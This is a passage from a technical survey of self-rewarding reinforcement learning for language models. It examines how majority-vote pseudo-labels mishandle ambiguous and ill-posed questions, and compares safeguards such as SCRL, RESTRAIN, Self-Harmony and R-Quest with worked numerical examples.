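The habit of supplying a missing condition is different, because GRPO reinforces the reasoning along with the answer. If many ill-posed questions produce votes like the one on the train question, training repeatedly rewards supplying the condition and penalises declining to answer. The length rule similarly favoured one kind of response everywhere.

Well-posed questions may not counteract this habit either. "Cannot be determined" is a wrong answer to them, so training penalises it even with a perfect answer key. Other questions in the batch can correct a mistake about zeros because they reward better arithmetic. They don't reward noticing that a speed is missing unless some of them have "cannot be determined" as their correct answer. A few ill-posed questions might therefore make the model less likely to question a faulty problem while hardly affecting its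 mathematics scores.

Errors have more chances to align when a model generates its own questions. *Questioning the Questions* found that R-Zero's questions narrowed to a few types. The same flaw could therefore recur many times in one batch. In the earlier repair experiment, the solver scored lower with invalid questions than with repaired ones, but the researchers didn't measure whether the errors were aligned.

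If the model prefers different kinds of reading on different ambiguous questions, the effects of training on them should largely cancel. But if it always excludes the first date from a count of days, training reinforces that preference on every such question. The closest evidence comes from Zhu and Kang, who studied translating ordinary questions into database queries. Human annotators had made many errors in this data, partly because the questions were ambiguous. Correcting 372 of 600 examples raised accuracy after training by 5.7% to 12.1% across five models. The labels came from people instead of votes, and the researchers didn't separate ambiguity from other causes of error, but the mistakes clearly didn't cancel completely.

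## Can votes tell an ambiguous question from a hard one?

The vote count alone doesn't give developers enough information to recognise ambiguous and ill-posed questions and remove them before training. The earlier questions about the zeros, the March dates and the train can all produce a 6–4 vote, even though the winning answer is wrong for the zeros, acceptable for the dates and invented for the train.

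Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *The Illusion of Certainty*. They define a model's error as the distance (KL divergence) between the correct distribution of answers and the model's own. If the correct distribution is 60–40, a model that splits 60–40 has an error of 0. If only the less common answer is right, the model's error is −log 0.4 ≈ 0.92. For any model distribution over K answers, one possible correct distribution makes the error 0 and another makes it at least log K, so no formula that uses only the model's distribution can tell these cases apart.

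Tomov and colleagues also tested how well the entropy of a model's answers, a measure of how widely they spread, ranks questions by the model's error. On trivia questions with one answer, entropy ordered pairs of questions correctly 73% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. On two sets that include questions with several valid answers, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", it did so only 52% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They estimated the correct answer distributions from how often facts appear together in Wikipedia, so those distributions are rough.

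### Models that estimate who is wrong

Researchers who collect labels from people have long used more than the vote count. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records when nobody knows the true responses. Their method alternates between a maximisation step, which estimates the error rates from the current guesses about the true responses, and an expectation step, which uses those rates to update the guesses.

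Suppose workers A, B and C each label 20 comments as "fine" or "abusive", and ten of the comments are labelled abusive by a majority. If we use the majority labels as the first guesses, the maximisation step might give these rates.

| Worker | Says "abusive" when the comment is abusive | Says "abusive" when the comment is fine |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.1 |

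Now take a comment that A called abusive and the other two called fine. The expectation step multiplies the frequency of each true label by the probability of each worker's report:

- abusive: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072
- fine: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0405

The probability that the comment is abusive is 0.072/(0.072 + 0.0405) = 64%, so the method labels it abusive despite the 2–1 majority for "fine". B and C often miss abuse, so their "fine" votes are weak evidence. The next maximisation step counts this comment as 0.64 of an abusive comment and 0.36 of a fine one, and the process repeats until the estimates stop changing.

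The 64% is the probability that the comment's one true label is "abusive". Even if the comment is sarcastic and has two reasonable readings, the method assumes one is correct and treats the other as a mistake.

GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues proposed in 2009, adds a property of the item. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets it out, annotator m labels item i correctly with probability

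1 / (1 + exp(−α_m β_i)),

where α is the annotator's ability and β is higher for easier items. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time when β is 2, but only 60% of the time when β is 0.2. As β approaches 0, the probability approaches one half. GLAD can therefore explain a 6–4 vote as the work of competent annotators on a difficult item.

It would explain a 6–4 split between two readings in the same way. The two papers that describe the parameter differ on what it means. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* calls it difficulty, while *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) describes an item with a very high 1/β as "very ambiguous". Both descriptions fit the formula, because GLAD, like Dawid and Skene's method and the surprisingly popular rule, assumes one true label per item. GLAD and Dawid and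 Skene's method remain standard baselines, for example in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026).

#### Samples are not annotators

Dawid and Skene's method improves on a majority vote by using differences between annotators. Worker A labels many comments, so A's record on the others helps to interpret A's label on this one. Samples from one model have no such record, because the third sample on one question is no more related to the third sample on the next question than to its first or second. Every sample position therefore has the same underlying error rates. If the labels are also equally common and the errors symmetric, the method gives the same result as a majority vote.

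GLAD doesn't help tell ambiguous questions from hard ones either. If every sample has the same ability, the fitted value of αβ for a large vote with majority share s is close to log(s/(1 − s)), which is the majority share on a different scale.

Using several models as annotators would supply distinct records, but both methods assume that annotators err independently once the true label and the item's difficulty are fixed. Models that share a default answer violate this assumption, and Dawid and Skene's method would treat their agreement as evidence that they are all reliable. Their method also needs a fixed set of labels that recur across items, which questions with numerical answers don't have.

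### Disagreement as information about the item

Other researchers reject the assumption of one true label. Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that the usual effort to minimise annotator disagreement neglects genuine variation, which can come from subjectivity or from several plausible answers. In *CrowdTruth 2.0*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) treat disagreement as a measurement and score the ambiguity of workers, items and labels separately.

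An earlier CrowdTruth paper, *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (2017), explains how to tell these sources of disagreement apart. Workers labelled how medical terms in a sentence relate to each other. An unclear sentence should cause workers to disagree about that sentence. A careless worker should disagree with others on most sentences, and an unclear relation should cause disagreement wherever workers try to apply it.

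Some evidence suggests that human disagreement can be a good sign of ambiguity, at least where annotators are competent and the task is easy for them. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) cites a study of part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on) in which most disagreements came from cases that linguists also consider debatable, rather than from careless work.

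Neither condition is safe to assume for a language model's samples. Sixty-four samples on one question can show only the first CrowdTruth pattern, disagreement about that question, which hard questions also produce. People labelling nouns rarely fail for lack of skill, but a small model counting zeros often does.

### Does agreement predict where voting hurts?

More modestly, the count could be used to predict which majorities are wrong, whatever the reason. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested this on all 198 multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question about 64 times. Bahuguna preregistered the main predictions for 151 of the questions and compared the accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample.

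Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were larger than the losses.

The high percentages are less surprising than they look, because a vote must do worse than a random sample whenever the majority is wrong but some samples are right. Qwen's majority was wrong on 63% of the questions, and nearly all of those had at least one correct sample. The majority share separated right majorities from wrong ones poorly, which is the more informative result.

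| Majority share | Qwen: questions | Qwen: majority correct | Llama: questions | Llama: majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

For Qwen, strong agreement was some evidence of correctness, but almost half of the strongest majorities were wrong. For Llama, it was no evidence at all. (With only 35 questions in the last row, the figures don't show that Llama did worse when it agreed more.)

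Bahuguna also tried a rule that drew eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise held the full vote. Its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of always holding the full vote. Using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question would have reached 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, although these ceilings are somewhat too high because the choice was made and scored on the same samples. The rule had little chance of coming close to them, because an answer that wins at least six of eight samples will usually win the full vote too. Accepting it early therefore saves computation but rarely changes the result.

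The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities failed for a different reason. Bahuguna's rule averaged it over the whole response, so the rule mostly measured how predictable the model's prose was. Responses were about 602 tokens long, and only one token in each was the answer. In one set of responses, the average entropy was 0.2232 with the answer token and 0.2237 without it, while the answer token's own average was 0.0536.

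Measuring confidence at the answer token didn't solve the problem. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the chosen option was typically at least 780 million times as likely as the next best. Across the whole benchmark, correct samples were slightly more likely than incorrect ones to have a very large lead, but Bahuguna found no such difference among samples for the same question, which is the comparison that matters for a vote.

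Bahuguna explains the results for the two token measures but not the failure of agreement, and withdrew an earlier account that blamed all of it on poor confidence. Both models are small, and the questions are hard rather than ambiguous. But Bahuguna cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, who are unconnected with EMPO, that found a similar pattern when GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered financial questions. Those models answered about nine in ten questions correctly, but 60% of their errors were at least 80% consistent across rewordings of the question.

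### Fixing the reading

Changing a question can show whether it is ambiguous or hard, but sampling more answers to the same question can't. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has a model write several clarifications of a question, each fixing one reading. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification states that the country is the United States. The model then answers each clarified version several times.

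If the answers vary because the question is ambiguous, they should settle once the reading is fixed. If they vary because the question is hard, fixing the reading shouldn't help. Hou and colleagues express this by splitting the entropy of the combined answers into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy within readings + difference between readings.

The second part is the mutual information between the answer and the clarification, meaning how much knowing the chosen reading reduces uncertainty about the answer. Both parts are zero or more. The table applies the formula to two votes that look identical when combined, each with two equally likely readings.

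| | Answers A and B under reading 1 | Answers A and B under reading 2 | Combined vote | Total entropy | Within readings | Between readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | 95–5 | 5–95 | 50–50 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Hard question | 50–50 | 50–50 | 50–50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the first row, the votes under each reading have an entropy of −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits, so the difference between readings accounts for the remaining 0.71 bits. In the second row, fixing the reading leaves the entropy unchanged.

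The test doesn't separate ambiguous questions from ill-posed ones with a missing condition. Clarifying the train question with speeds of 60, 80 and 100 km/h would produce three different arrival times, so nearly all of the entropy would lie between "readings", as it does for the March question. A contradictory question fits the test less well, because clarifying it means removing a condition instead of adding one.

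#### How well does it work?

Hou and colleagues used the entropy between readings to detect ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that people had marked as ambiguous or clear. With clarifications from GPT-4 and answers from GPT-3.5, the AUROC (the probability that a random ambiguous question scores higher than a random clear one) was 71.7%. The entropy of ordinary answers, with no fixed readings, gave 54.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

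With clarifications written by people, the figure was 89.8%. The main difficulty therefore seems to be finding the possible readings, and stronger models haven't clearly solved it. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on AmbigQA and reported scores of 72.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 64% with two large open models. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and samples of questions.

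*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) reports a method that separates ambiguous from clear questions better than Hou and colleagues' method does, and also identifies which part of a question causes the ambiguity. Even imperfect detection can be useful. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that uncertainty predicted a model's errors better when combined with information about whether the question was ambiguous. Predicted ambiguity labels often worked at least as well as human ones.

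#### What the test needs

The test needs a list of plausible readings, a model that follows each one, and several answers per reading. With only one answer per reading, the entropy within each reading is always zero, so the test would count any disagreement on a hard question as ambiguity.

Even with many answers, a hard question can look ambiguous if two clarifications mean the same thing but their wording leads to different answers. Nahum and colleagues prove that this produces entropy between clarifications even when the question has only one reading. On the zeros question, one phrasing might lead the model to count the extra factors in 25 and 50, while another doesn't.

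They therefore propose measuring ambiguity without using answers. A model writes clarifications of the question, groups those with the same meaning, and estimates how likely each reading is. The ambiguity score is the entropy of these readings. Averaged over three benchmarks, this method detected ambiguity slightly better than the best answer-based method (63.3% against 60.9%) and needed about three model calls per question instead of five to eight. The result suggests that most of the usable information about ambiguity comes from examining the question rather than counting answers.

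The model that writes the clarifications can also remove the ambiguity by accident, because a model asked to rephrase an ambiguous question may first settle on one meaning (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Detect Before You Disambiguate*). The paper instead makes small mechanical edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym or "who" with "which person", and checks whether the answers change. In one test on questions about images, letting a model paraphrase freely reduced AUROC from 71% to 64%. On text questions, the mechanical edits reached an AUROC of only 50% to 65%, compared with 49% to 56% for the entropy of ordinary answers.

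### When every sample gives the same default

If all the samples answer 11:00 to the train question, the vote has no entropy to split. Hou and colleagues' test could still detect the problem, because it calculates entropy from answers to the clarified questions instead of the original vote. A clarification that sets the speed at 80 km/h should change the answer to 10:30. But the model has to propose that clarification first, and a model that always assumes 60 km/h may treat the question as clear and propose nothing.

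The test also fails if the model gives the same answer under every reading. Nahum and colleagues prove that the entropy between readings is then zero, however many readings there are. Sometimes this is harmless. For example, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether people measure to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. In other cases, the model doesn't know the answer under one reading and reuses the answer from another.

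Chen and colleagues found signs of shared defaults in their own detector's mistakes. In a test with Gemma-3-27B on questions about images, the detector missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions. Nearly all of the missed questions were unclear about which object they meant, and 69 produced at most two different answers across all the edits. The model seems to have kept answering about the most noticeable object.

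Whether a vote splits also depends on what the model has learned. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?". The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned about only one of the films can give a unanimous vote. Tang and colleagues found that larger models could supply more of the valid answers to such questions, though even the strongest fell well short of supplying them all. Better knowledge could therefore lower the majority share on an ambiguous question but should raise it on a hard one.

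Tang and colleagues' method asks a model to list possible answers. For each one, the model writes a clarification that would make it correct, then answers the clarified question afresh. The method keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again. If no answers remain, the model should abstain. If one remains, it should give that answer, and if two or more remain, it should ask what the user meant. In seven of twelve combinations of model and data set, this recovered the valid answers within the model's knowledge better than the alternatives did. But a model can also reliably repeat a false answer, and Tang and colleagues note that such errors are hard to distinguish from knowledge without access to the model's internals.

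## Which safeguards work without outside information, and how far do they go?

Safeguards that use only a model's own answers can withhold the pseudo-label when votes are scattered or closely split, but they do little about a default answer that nearly every sample gives. Two safeguards discussed earlier have similar limits. Exploration bonuses keep the model producing rival answers but don't identify the right one, and subtracting agreement across different questions misses defaults that depend on the wording. Other methods change which votes count, how much they count, or where they come from.

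The table compares these methods on three inputs, each with an invented vote of 20 samples. The first and third inputs are the train question with the missing speed, answered by two different models. One model assumes various speeds, with none dominant, and the other nearly always assumes 60 km/h. The second input is the March question.

| Input | Vote | Majority share | Lead over runner-up | Leader's advantage under a plain vote |
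|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 10:12 (two), "cannot be determined" (one), 17 other times (one each) | 0.10 | 0.05 | +3.00 |
| Split | 7 days (ten), 6 days (nine), 8 days (one) | 0.50 | 0.05 | +1.00 |
| Default | 11:00 (eighteen), 10:30 (one), "cannot be determined" (one) | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.33 |

Researchers have tested the methods almost entirely on questions with recorded answers, so the outcomes below for these three inputs are calculated from each method's rules rather than measured in experiments.

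### Thresholds on share and lead

Yan and colleagues' method, SCRL, accepts a pseudo-label only if its majority share is at least 0.375 and its lead over the runner-up is more than 0.125. The scattered input fails both tests and the split input fails the second, so neither gets a positive label. The default input passes both easily.

SCRL also gives negative labels to answers that look wrong. An answer gets one if its share is below 0.125 and the responses behind it were at least as uncertain as the group's average, measured by the entropy of their next-token probabilities. A sample whose answer has share p then earns

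- p, if its answer has the positive label;
- p − 0.125, if its answer has a negative label;
- 0 otherwise.

In all three cases, SCRL subtracts 0.1 times the difference between the answer's entropy and the group's average.

A question still affects training when its positive label is withheld, because GRPO rescales whatever differences in reward remain. If ten of the single-vote answers to the scattered input get negative labels, each of those ten receives a reward of −0.075 and the others receive 0, ignoring the small entropy term. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of −1 and +1, so training still makes some of the invented arrival times more likely. "Cannot be determined" could become either more or less likely.

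On the split input, only the rare answer of 8 can get a negative label. If 8 doesn't get one, only the entropy term separates the readings. Suppose the responses that answer 7 have an average entropy of 0.25 and those that answer 6 have 0.27. Their rewards differ by only 0.002, but if we leave out the one sample that answered 8, GRPO gives the 7s an advantage of about +0.95 and the 6s about −1.05. A plain vote would have almost the same effect, except that it would favour the more common reading instead of the one with lower entropy.

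The filter also uses the votes in each group, which vary by chance. If a model's underlying preferences are split 50–45–5, one of the two main readings will lead by more than 0.125 in about 31% of groups of 64 samples and 43% of groups of 32. The threshold therefore slows the drift towards one reading but doesn't stop it.

Yan and colleagues compared SCRL with TTRL on two Qwen models, using five benchmarks and two group sizes. SCRL did better in 16 of the 20 comparisons. With 32 samples per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 26.9% on AIME 2025 with SCRL and 16.8% with TTRL. Its average over the five benchmarks was 49.3% with SCRL and 41.6% with TTRL, but most of that gap came from Minerva, a set of physics-based problems on which TTRL collapsed. Without Minerva, the averages are 51.2% and 48.4%.

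The smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored lower with SCRL than with TTRL on Minerva, by 2.1 points with 32 samples and 4.0 with 64. The other two losses were 0.1 points each. Yan and colleagues blame the thresholds for positive labels, which few answers met. They say the model lacked the physics knowledge for many of these problems, and its correct answers came in several numerical forms, which split the vote.

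The negative labels seem to matter more than the thresholds. For Qwen2.5-3B, removing the thresholds lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 8.4% to 3.9% but raised it slightly on the easier AMC problems. Removing the negative labels lowered accuracy to 1.2% on AIME 2025 and from 41.5% to 37.7% on AMC. These labels were almost always correct on AMC, since a rare answer to a competition problem is usually wrong. But a rare answer to the March question reflects an acceptable reading, and a rare answer to the train question may be the only good reply.

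SCRL reduces exploration, though less than TTRL does. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B had a 67.5% chance of solving an AMC problem in at least one of 16 samples. After training on AIME 2025, the chance was 60.2% with SCRL and 54.2% with TTRL.

### What would a stricter threshold cost?

To reject the default input, the share threshold would have to be above 0.9, and few hard questions would pass it. In Bahuguna's test on GPQA Diamond, even a threshold of 0.75 would discard more than half of the right majority labels from Qwen2.5-7B. It would keep 31 right labels and 28 wrong ones and discard 42 right ones, raising label accuracy from 37% to 53%.

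The same threshold would discard 97 questions whose majority answer is wrong. This prevents the model from being trained against its own correct samples, but it also means the model learns nothing from hard questions that it can sometimes solve.

Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, found that for many DAPO problems the correct answer appeared among 64 samples but lost the vote. They also tested Shafayat and colleagues' filter, which limits training to questions with strong majorities. With the filter, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 42.8% over six benchmarks, barely above the 42.2% it reached with ordinary TTRL.

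### Weighting votes and questions

Yu and colleagues' own method, RESTRAIN, keeps every question but varies its influence.

1. Each distinct answer takes a turn as the pseudo-label. RESTRAIN adds up the resulting updates, with more weight for more common answers.
2. If the leading answer has fewer votes than a set minimum, every reward becomes 0 and every sample gets the same negative advantage.
3. Each question has a fixed weight, which rises with the majority share that the untrained model gave it.

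This handles the split input better than a threshold does. If the weights in the first rule equal the vote shares, samples that answer 7 get a combined advantage of +0.08, those that answer 6 get −0.01, and the one that answers 8 gets −0.69. A plain vote would give +1, −1 and −1. The two main readings stay nearly balanced, although the third is still penalised. Yu and colleagues use an adjustable curve instead of the raw shares, and a steep curve would bring the result closer to a plain vote.

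On the scattered input, the second rule discourages all 20 samples equally, including the one that says the time can't be determined. On the default input, its advantages are +0.28 for 11:00 and −2.49 for "cannot be determined", close to those of a plain vote. The third rule makes the problem worse because it gives the strongest majorities the largest weights. If a question's weight equals its initial majority share, the default input counts nine times as much as the scattered one.

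RESTRAIN raised the six-benchmark average of Qwen3-4B-Base to 51.0%, close to the 51.4% achieved by training with reference answers. Its drawback is how it handles the hardest questions. They start with weak majorities, so they mostly produce penalties, and their weights stay small even if the model later learns to solve them.

#### Are soft rewards more accurate?

One argument for weighting is that a graded reward does less damage when the majority is wrong. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL*, compare the majority-vote reward with a graded reward equal to each answer's vote share. They prove that the graded reward is closer to the reference-answer reward when the majority is wrong and the right answer is the second most common, or tied for second.

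The 6–3–1 vote on the zeros question meets this condition. Using vote shares instead of a majority vote reduces the average error in the rewards from 0.9 to 0.58. But GRPO uses differences in reward within the group, where the improvement is smaller. The correct answer's advantage rises from −1.22 to −0.89, so training still makes that answer less likely.

Tan and colleagues also have evidence in favour of withholding rewards in doubtful cases. They trained a small Qwen model on synthetic arithmetic and added controlled errors to the rewards. With total error held constant, the model performed better when more of the error came from under-rewarding right answers and less from over-rewarding wrong ones. At least for questions with right answers, a filter that sometimes withholds a deserved reward should therefore do less harm than a vote that rewards the same number of wrong samples.

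#### Weighting pairs within a question

Wang and colleagues build on their analysis of pseudo-label errors with a method called PC-Dr.DPO. It uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In each pair, the preferred response is the one whose answer matches the pseudo-label.

PC-Dr.DPO keeps weak votes but gives more weight to pairs in which training has already moved the model towards the preferred response, especially when the majority share is low. The model needs little further change on these pairs, so the update tends to be smaller.

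Suppose a question has two pairs, and the model favours the preferred response with probability 0.6 in one and 0.4 in the other. With the method's base temperature set to 1, the first pair gets 61% of the weight when the majority share is 0.9 and 98% when it is 0.1. The method's upper limit on update size is about 16% lower at the smaller share. The scattered input therefore still pushes the model towards 10:12, though a little less, and the default input trains at almost full strength. The rule also has no effect until the model has moved away from the copy that produced the samples, because until then the probability is 0.5 for every pair.

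PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the strongest of three competing methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but in two of those 24 all the methods collapsed. Replacing its variable weighting with a fixed one lowered the AMC score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 45.8% to 42.0%, so variable weighting seems to help on ordinary questions.

A second part of the method can lock in a default answer. When all 32 samples in a group agree, PC-Dr.DPO stores them, and if a later vote on that question disagrees, it trains the model on the stored responses instead. If a model answers 11:00 in 90% of samples, only 3% of groups will be unanimous. If training raises the share of 11:00 answers to 98%, about half of groups will be unanimous, and the method will then train the model back towards 11:00 whenever a later vote differs. On MATH500, removing the stored responses lowered a Llama model's accuracy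 from 58.4% to 56.3%, so storing them is useful when they are mostly right.

### Labels that don't follow the model

Computing each pseudo-label once before training, then freezing it, breaks the feedback loop between votes and updates. Shafayat and colleagues also proposed this, and Yu and colleagues tested it. After training on DAPO, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.1% with frozen labels and 42.2% with fresh votes. On 5,000 synthetic problems, frozen labels did slightly worse (41.4% against 41.8%).

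On the scattered input, freezing the first vote's label without a filter can be worse than voting again on each pass. Fresh votes would pick different arrival times, whose effects partly cancel, while a frozen label rewards the same arbitrary time on every pass. On the split input, the less common reading would win the initial 64-sample vote about a third of the time and then remain the target. On the default input, freezing changes nothing because the first vote already picks 11:00.

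Ni and colleagues combined frozen labels with a strict threshold in one of the few experiments where some inputs had no answer to find. Their video model had to mark an object with certain features, or leave the picture unchanged if no object had them. When there was no such object, a single generation from the original model left the picture unchanged only 0.6% of the time. But the false marks landed in different places, so a rule that accepted a location only if nine of ten generations marked it, and otherwise left the picture unchanged, was right on 99.3% of these pictures. After the model was trained on answers chosen this way, along with pictures altered to remove the matching object, a single generation was right on 98.8%.

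This approach treats disagreement as evidence that no answer exists and teaches the model to say so. An equivalent rule for text would replace a rejected pseudo-label with "cannot be determined". That label would be correct for the scattered input, but the rule would also teach the model to give up on hard questions with scattered answers and to call the March question unanswerable. The default input would still pass, because exactly nine in ten of its answers agree.

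Frozen labels also can't improve as the model does. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a compromise in which the votes come from a teacher, a slowly changing copy of the model. At each step, the teacher's weights move 1% or less of the way towards the current model's. Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on DAPO problems, scored 94.0% on GSM8K with this teacher, 88.4% with a teacher that never changed, and 91.7% with ordinary voting.

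The slow teacher kept training stable on every reported data set, but it required a second set of samples for each question. It starts as a copy of the model it teaches, so at first it gives the same three votes. The delay gives the model time to improve by training on other questions before a wrong majority becomes fixed. That may help with the zeros question but not with the train question.

### Can a second view from the same model catch a default?

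Another group of methods collects a second set of answers from the model under changed conditions and looks for an answer that stays the same. This is a version of the two views in co-training, except that both views come from one set of weights.

#### Rephrasing the question

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harmony*, have the model answer the original question and its own rephrased version, for example 16 times each. If an answer has share p₀ in the first group and p₁ in the second, its score is the harmonic mean of the two,

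2p₀p₁ / (p₀ + p₁),

and the answer with the highest score becomes the pseudo-label. This mean is low when either share is low. Suppose a wrong answer has 60% of the votes on the original wording and 5% on the rephrased one, while the right answer has 30% on both. Pooling the votes would pick the wrong answer, by 65 to 60. The harmonic mean picks the right one, by 0.30 to 0.09.

The paper derives this rule by assuming that the right answer is about equally likely under both wordings, while the share of each wrong answer varies. The derivation also requires every answer's two shares to add up to less than 1. The paper calls the excluded case trivial and says majority voting can solve it. But a default answer with a 90% share under both wordings has a sum of 1.8, so the excluded case includes the input that majority voting handles worst.

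On that input, Self-Harmony would pick 11:00, because the default is as stable under rewording as a right answer would be. On the split input, it would favour whichever reading the model gave more consistently across the two wordings, which may depend on how the model reworded the input. The rule cannot abstain on the scattered input either. If the model chose among 100 equally likely times, two groups of 16 answers would share at least one time in about 92% of cases, and one of the shared times would become the label.

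Self-Harmony ranked first or tied for first in 28 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. It used the same total number of samples as its competitors, so the second view halved the number available for the original question. The harmonic mean accounts for only a small part of the gain. On MATH500, replacing it with a majority vote in each group lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 79.0% with Qwen3-8B-Base and from 78.5% to 77.3% with the 4-billion-parameter version.

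Zhang and colleagues tested a different use of rephrasing, in which the majority answer to each of two wordings of a question becomes the label for the other. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the rephrasings. Training stayed stable on the MATH problems but still collapsed on DAPO. They suggest that the MATH questions may have allowed more varied rephrasings. In Wang and colleagues' comparison for PC-Dr.DPO, this approach did worse than plain TTRL in 23 of 30 settings and better in two. Using agreement across wordings therefore does not reliably improve results, even on well-posed questions.

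#### Suppressing the favourite answer

*Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the question fixed and changes the model. The model answers 16 times, then a temporary copy of it is given one training step that makes its most confident tokens less likely, and the copy also answers 16 times. The pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its shares in the two sets. Samples that match the pseudo-label earn a reward of 1. If the ordinary majority answer is not chosen, samples that gave it still earn 0.5.

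Du and colleagues prove that this picks the right answer where a majority vote picks a wrong one, under three assumptions:

- a wrong answer is much more common than the right one in the ordinary samples;
- the temporary step removes a much larger fraction of the wrong answer's share than of the right answer's;
- the groups are large enough for vote shares to match the underlying probabilities.

The proof depends almost entirely on the second assumption, that the wrong answer's share in the second group shrinks towards zero while the right answer keeps some support. The harmonic mean then favours the right answer almost by definition. Nothing in the temporary step makes the assumption hold, because the step penalises confident tokens whether or not they lead to a mistake.

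On the default input, the assumption would have to hold to an extreme degree. If "cannot be determined" keeps its 5% in the second group, it wins only when 11:00 falls from 90% to below about 2.6%. Even if "cannot be determined" gained every vote that 11:00 lost, 11:00 would have to fall to about 5%. The same calculation applies to Self-Harmony, since both methods use the harmonic mean.

A smaller fall, such as 11:00 dropping from 90% to 30% when the step suppressed the model's habits, might still suggest that the answer is weakly supported. But the method uses the harmonic mean only to rank answers, so 11:00 would score 0.45 and win. Rejecting answers with large falls might catch some defaults, though someone would also need to show that right answers to hard questions don't fall as far. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when both groups converge on the same wrong answer,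 and that training can then reinforce that answer.

On the other two inputs, Dual Consensus behaves much like Self-Harmony. It can select an arbitrary time that appears in both groups of scattered answers, and it must pick one reading of the split question. The 0.5 reward makes that choice less one-sided if the second group overturns the first.

The measured gains over TTRL are modest. After training on DAPO, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 50.9% over eight benchmarks, compared with 50.2% for TTRL. After training directly on the test questions, it averaged 53.6% over four benchmarks, compared with 52.1% for TTRL. Most of the benefit doesn't come from choosing better labels. Replacing the harmonic mean with an ordinary majority vote lowered a five-benchmark average only from 56.3% to 56.0%, whereas removing the rule that keeps the second group's samples out of training when agreement is low reduced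 it to 53.4%.

Besides the extra samples, the method needs a temporary step of the right size. The average across five benchmarks was 56.3% with the chosen step size, 54.5% with one about 1.7 times as large, and 50.5% with one 3.3 times as large. Du and colleagues found that different models need different sizes. They judged these settings by benchmark accuracy, which requires an answer key, so a developer without reference answers would have no direct way to make the same choice.

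## What do outside checks and the option to reject a question add?

In the earlier vote on the train question, one of the ten sampled answers was that the speed was missing, and the majority-vote reward gave it an advantage of −1.22. If somebody had labelled the question as flawed and rewarded answers that identified the flaw, that answer would have received +3.00 and the nine invented times −0.33 each. Counting votes can't produce this result, because the votes don't contain the label. Several methods get such information from a stronger model, a computer program, a formal proof or a set of questions with known answers.

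### Training a solver to reject flawed questions

R-Quest, the remedy from *Questioning the Questions*, lets the solver answer INVALID. The solver first trains on 1,943 questions from five rounds of R-Zero, of which 1,141 are invalid. GPT-5.6-Sol supplied the labels by trying to solve each question and judging whether it was valid. It then worked out reference answers for the valid ones in a separate pass, and the researchers dropped questions whose answers they couldn't verify. A sample earns

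- 1 for a correct answer to a valid question, or for rejecting an invalid one;
- −0.5 for rejecting a valid question;
- 0 for any other answer.

The solver's verdicts then control which questions the system uses.

1. The proposer writes a question, and the solver responds nine times to a prompt that allows INVALID.
2. If more than half of the responses are INVALID, the question stays out of the training data. The proposer earns ½ minus the fraction of INVALID responses, so it can lose up to 0.5.
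3. If the question passes, the solver answers it ten more times with an ordinary prompt that doesn't offer INVALID. The proposer earns min(s, 1 − s), where s is the majority share.
4. A frozen copy of the base model compares the question with eight others from the same batch. If any of them is essentially the same exercise, the proposer's reward becomes 0.
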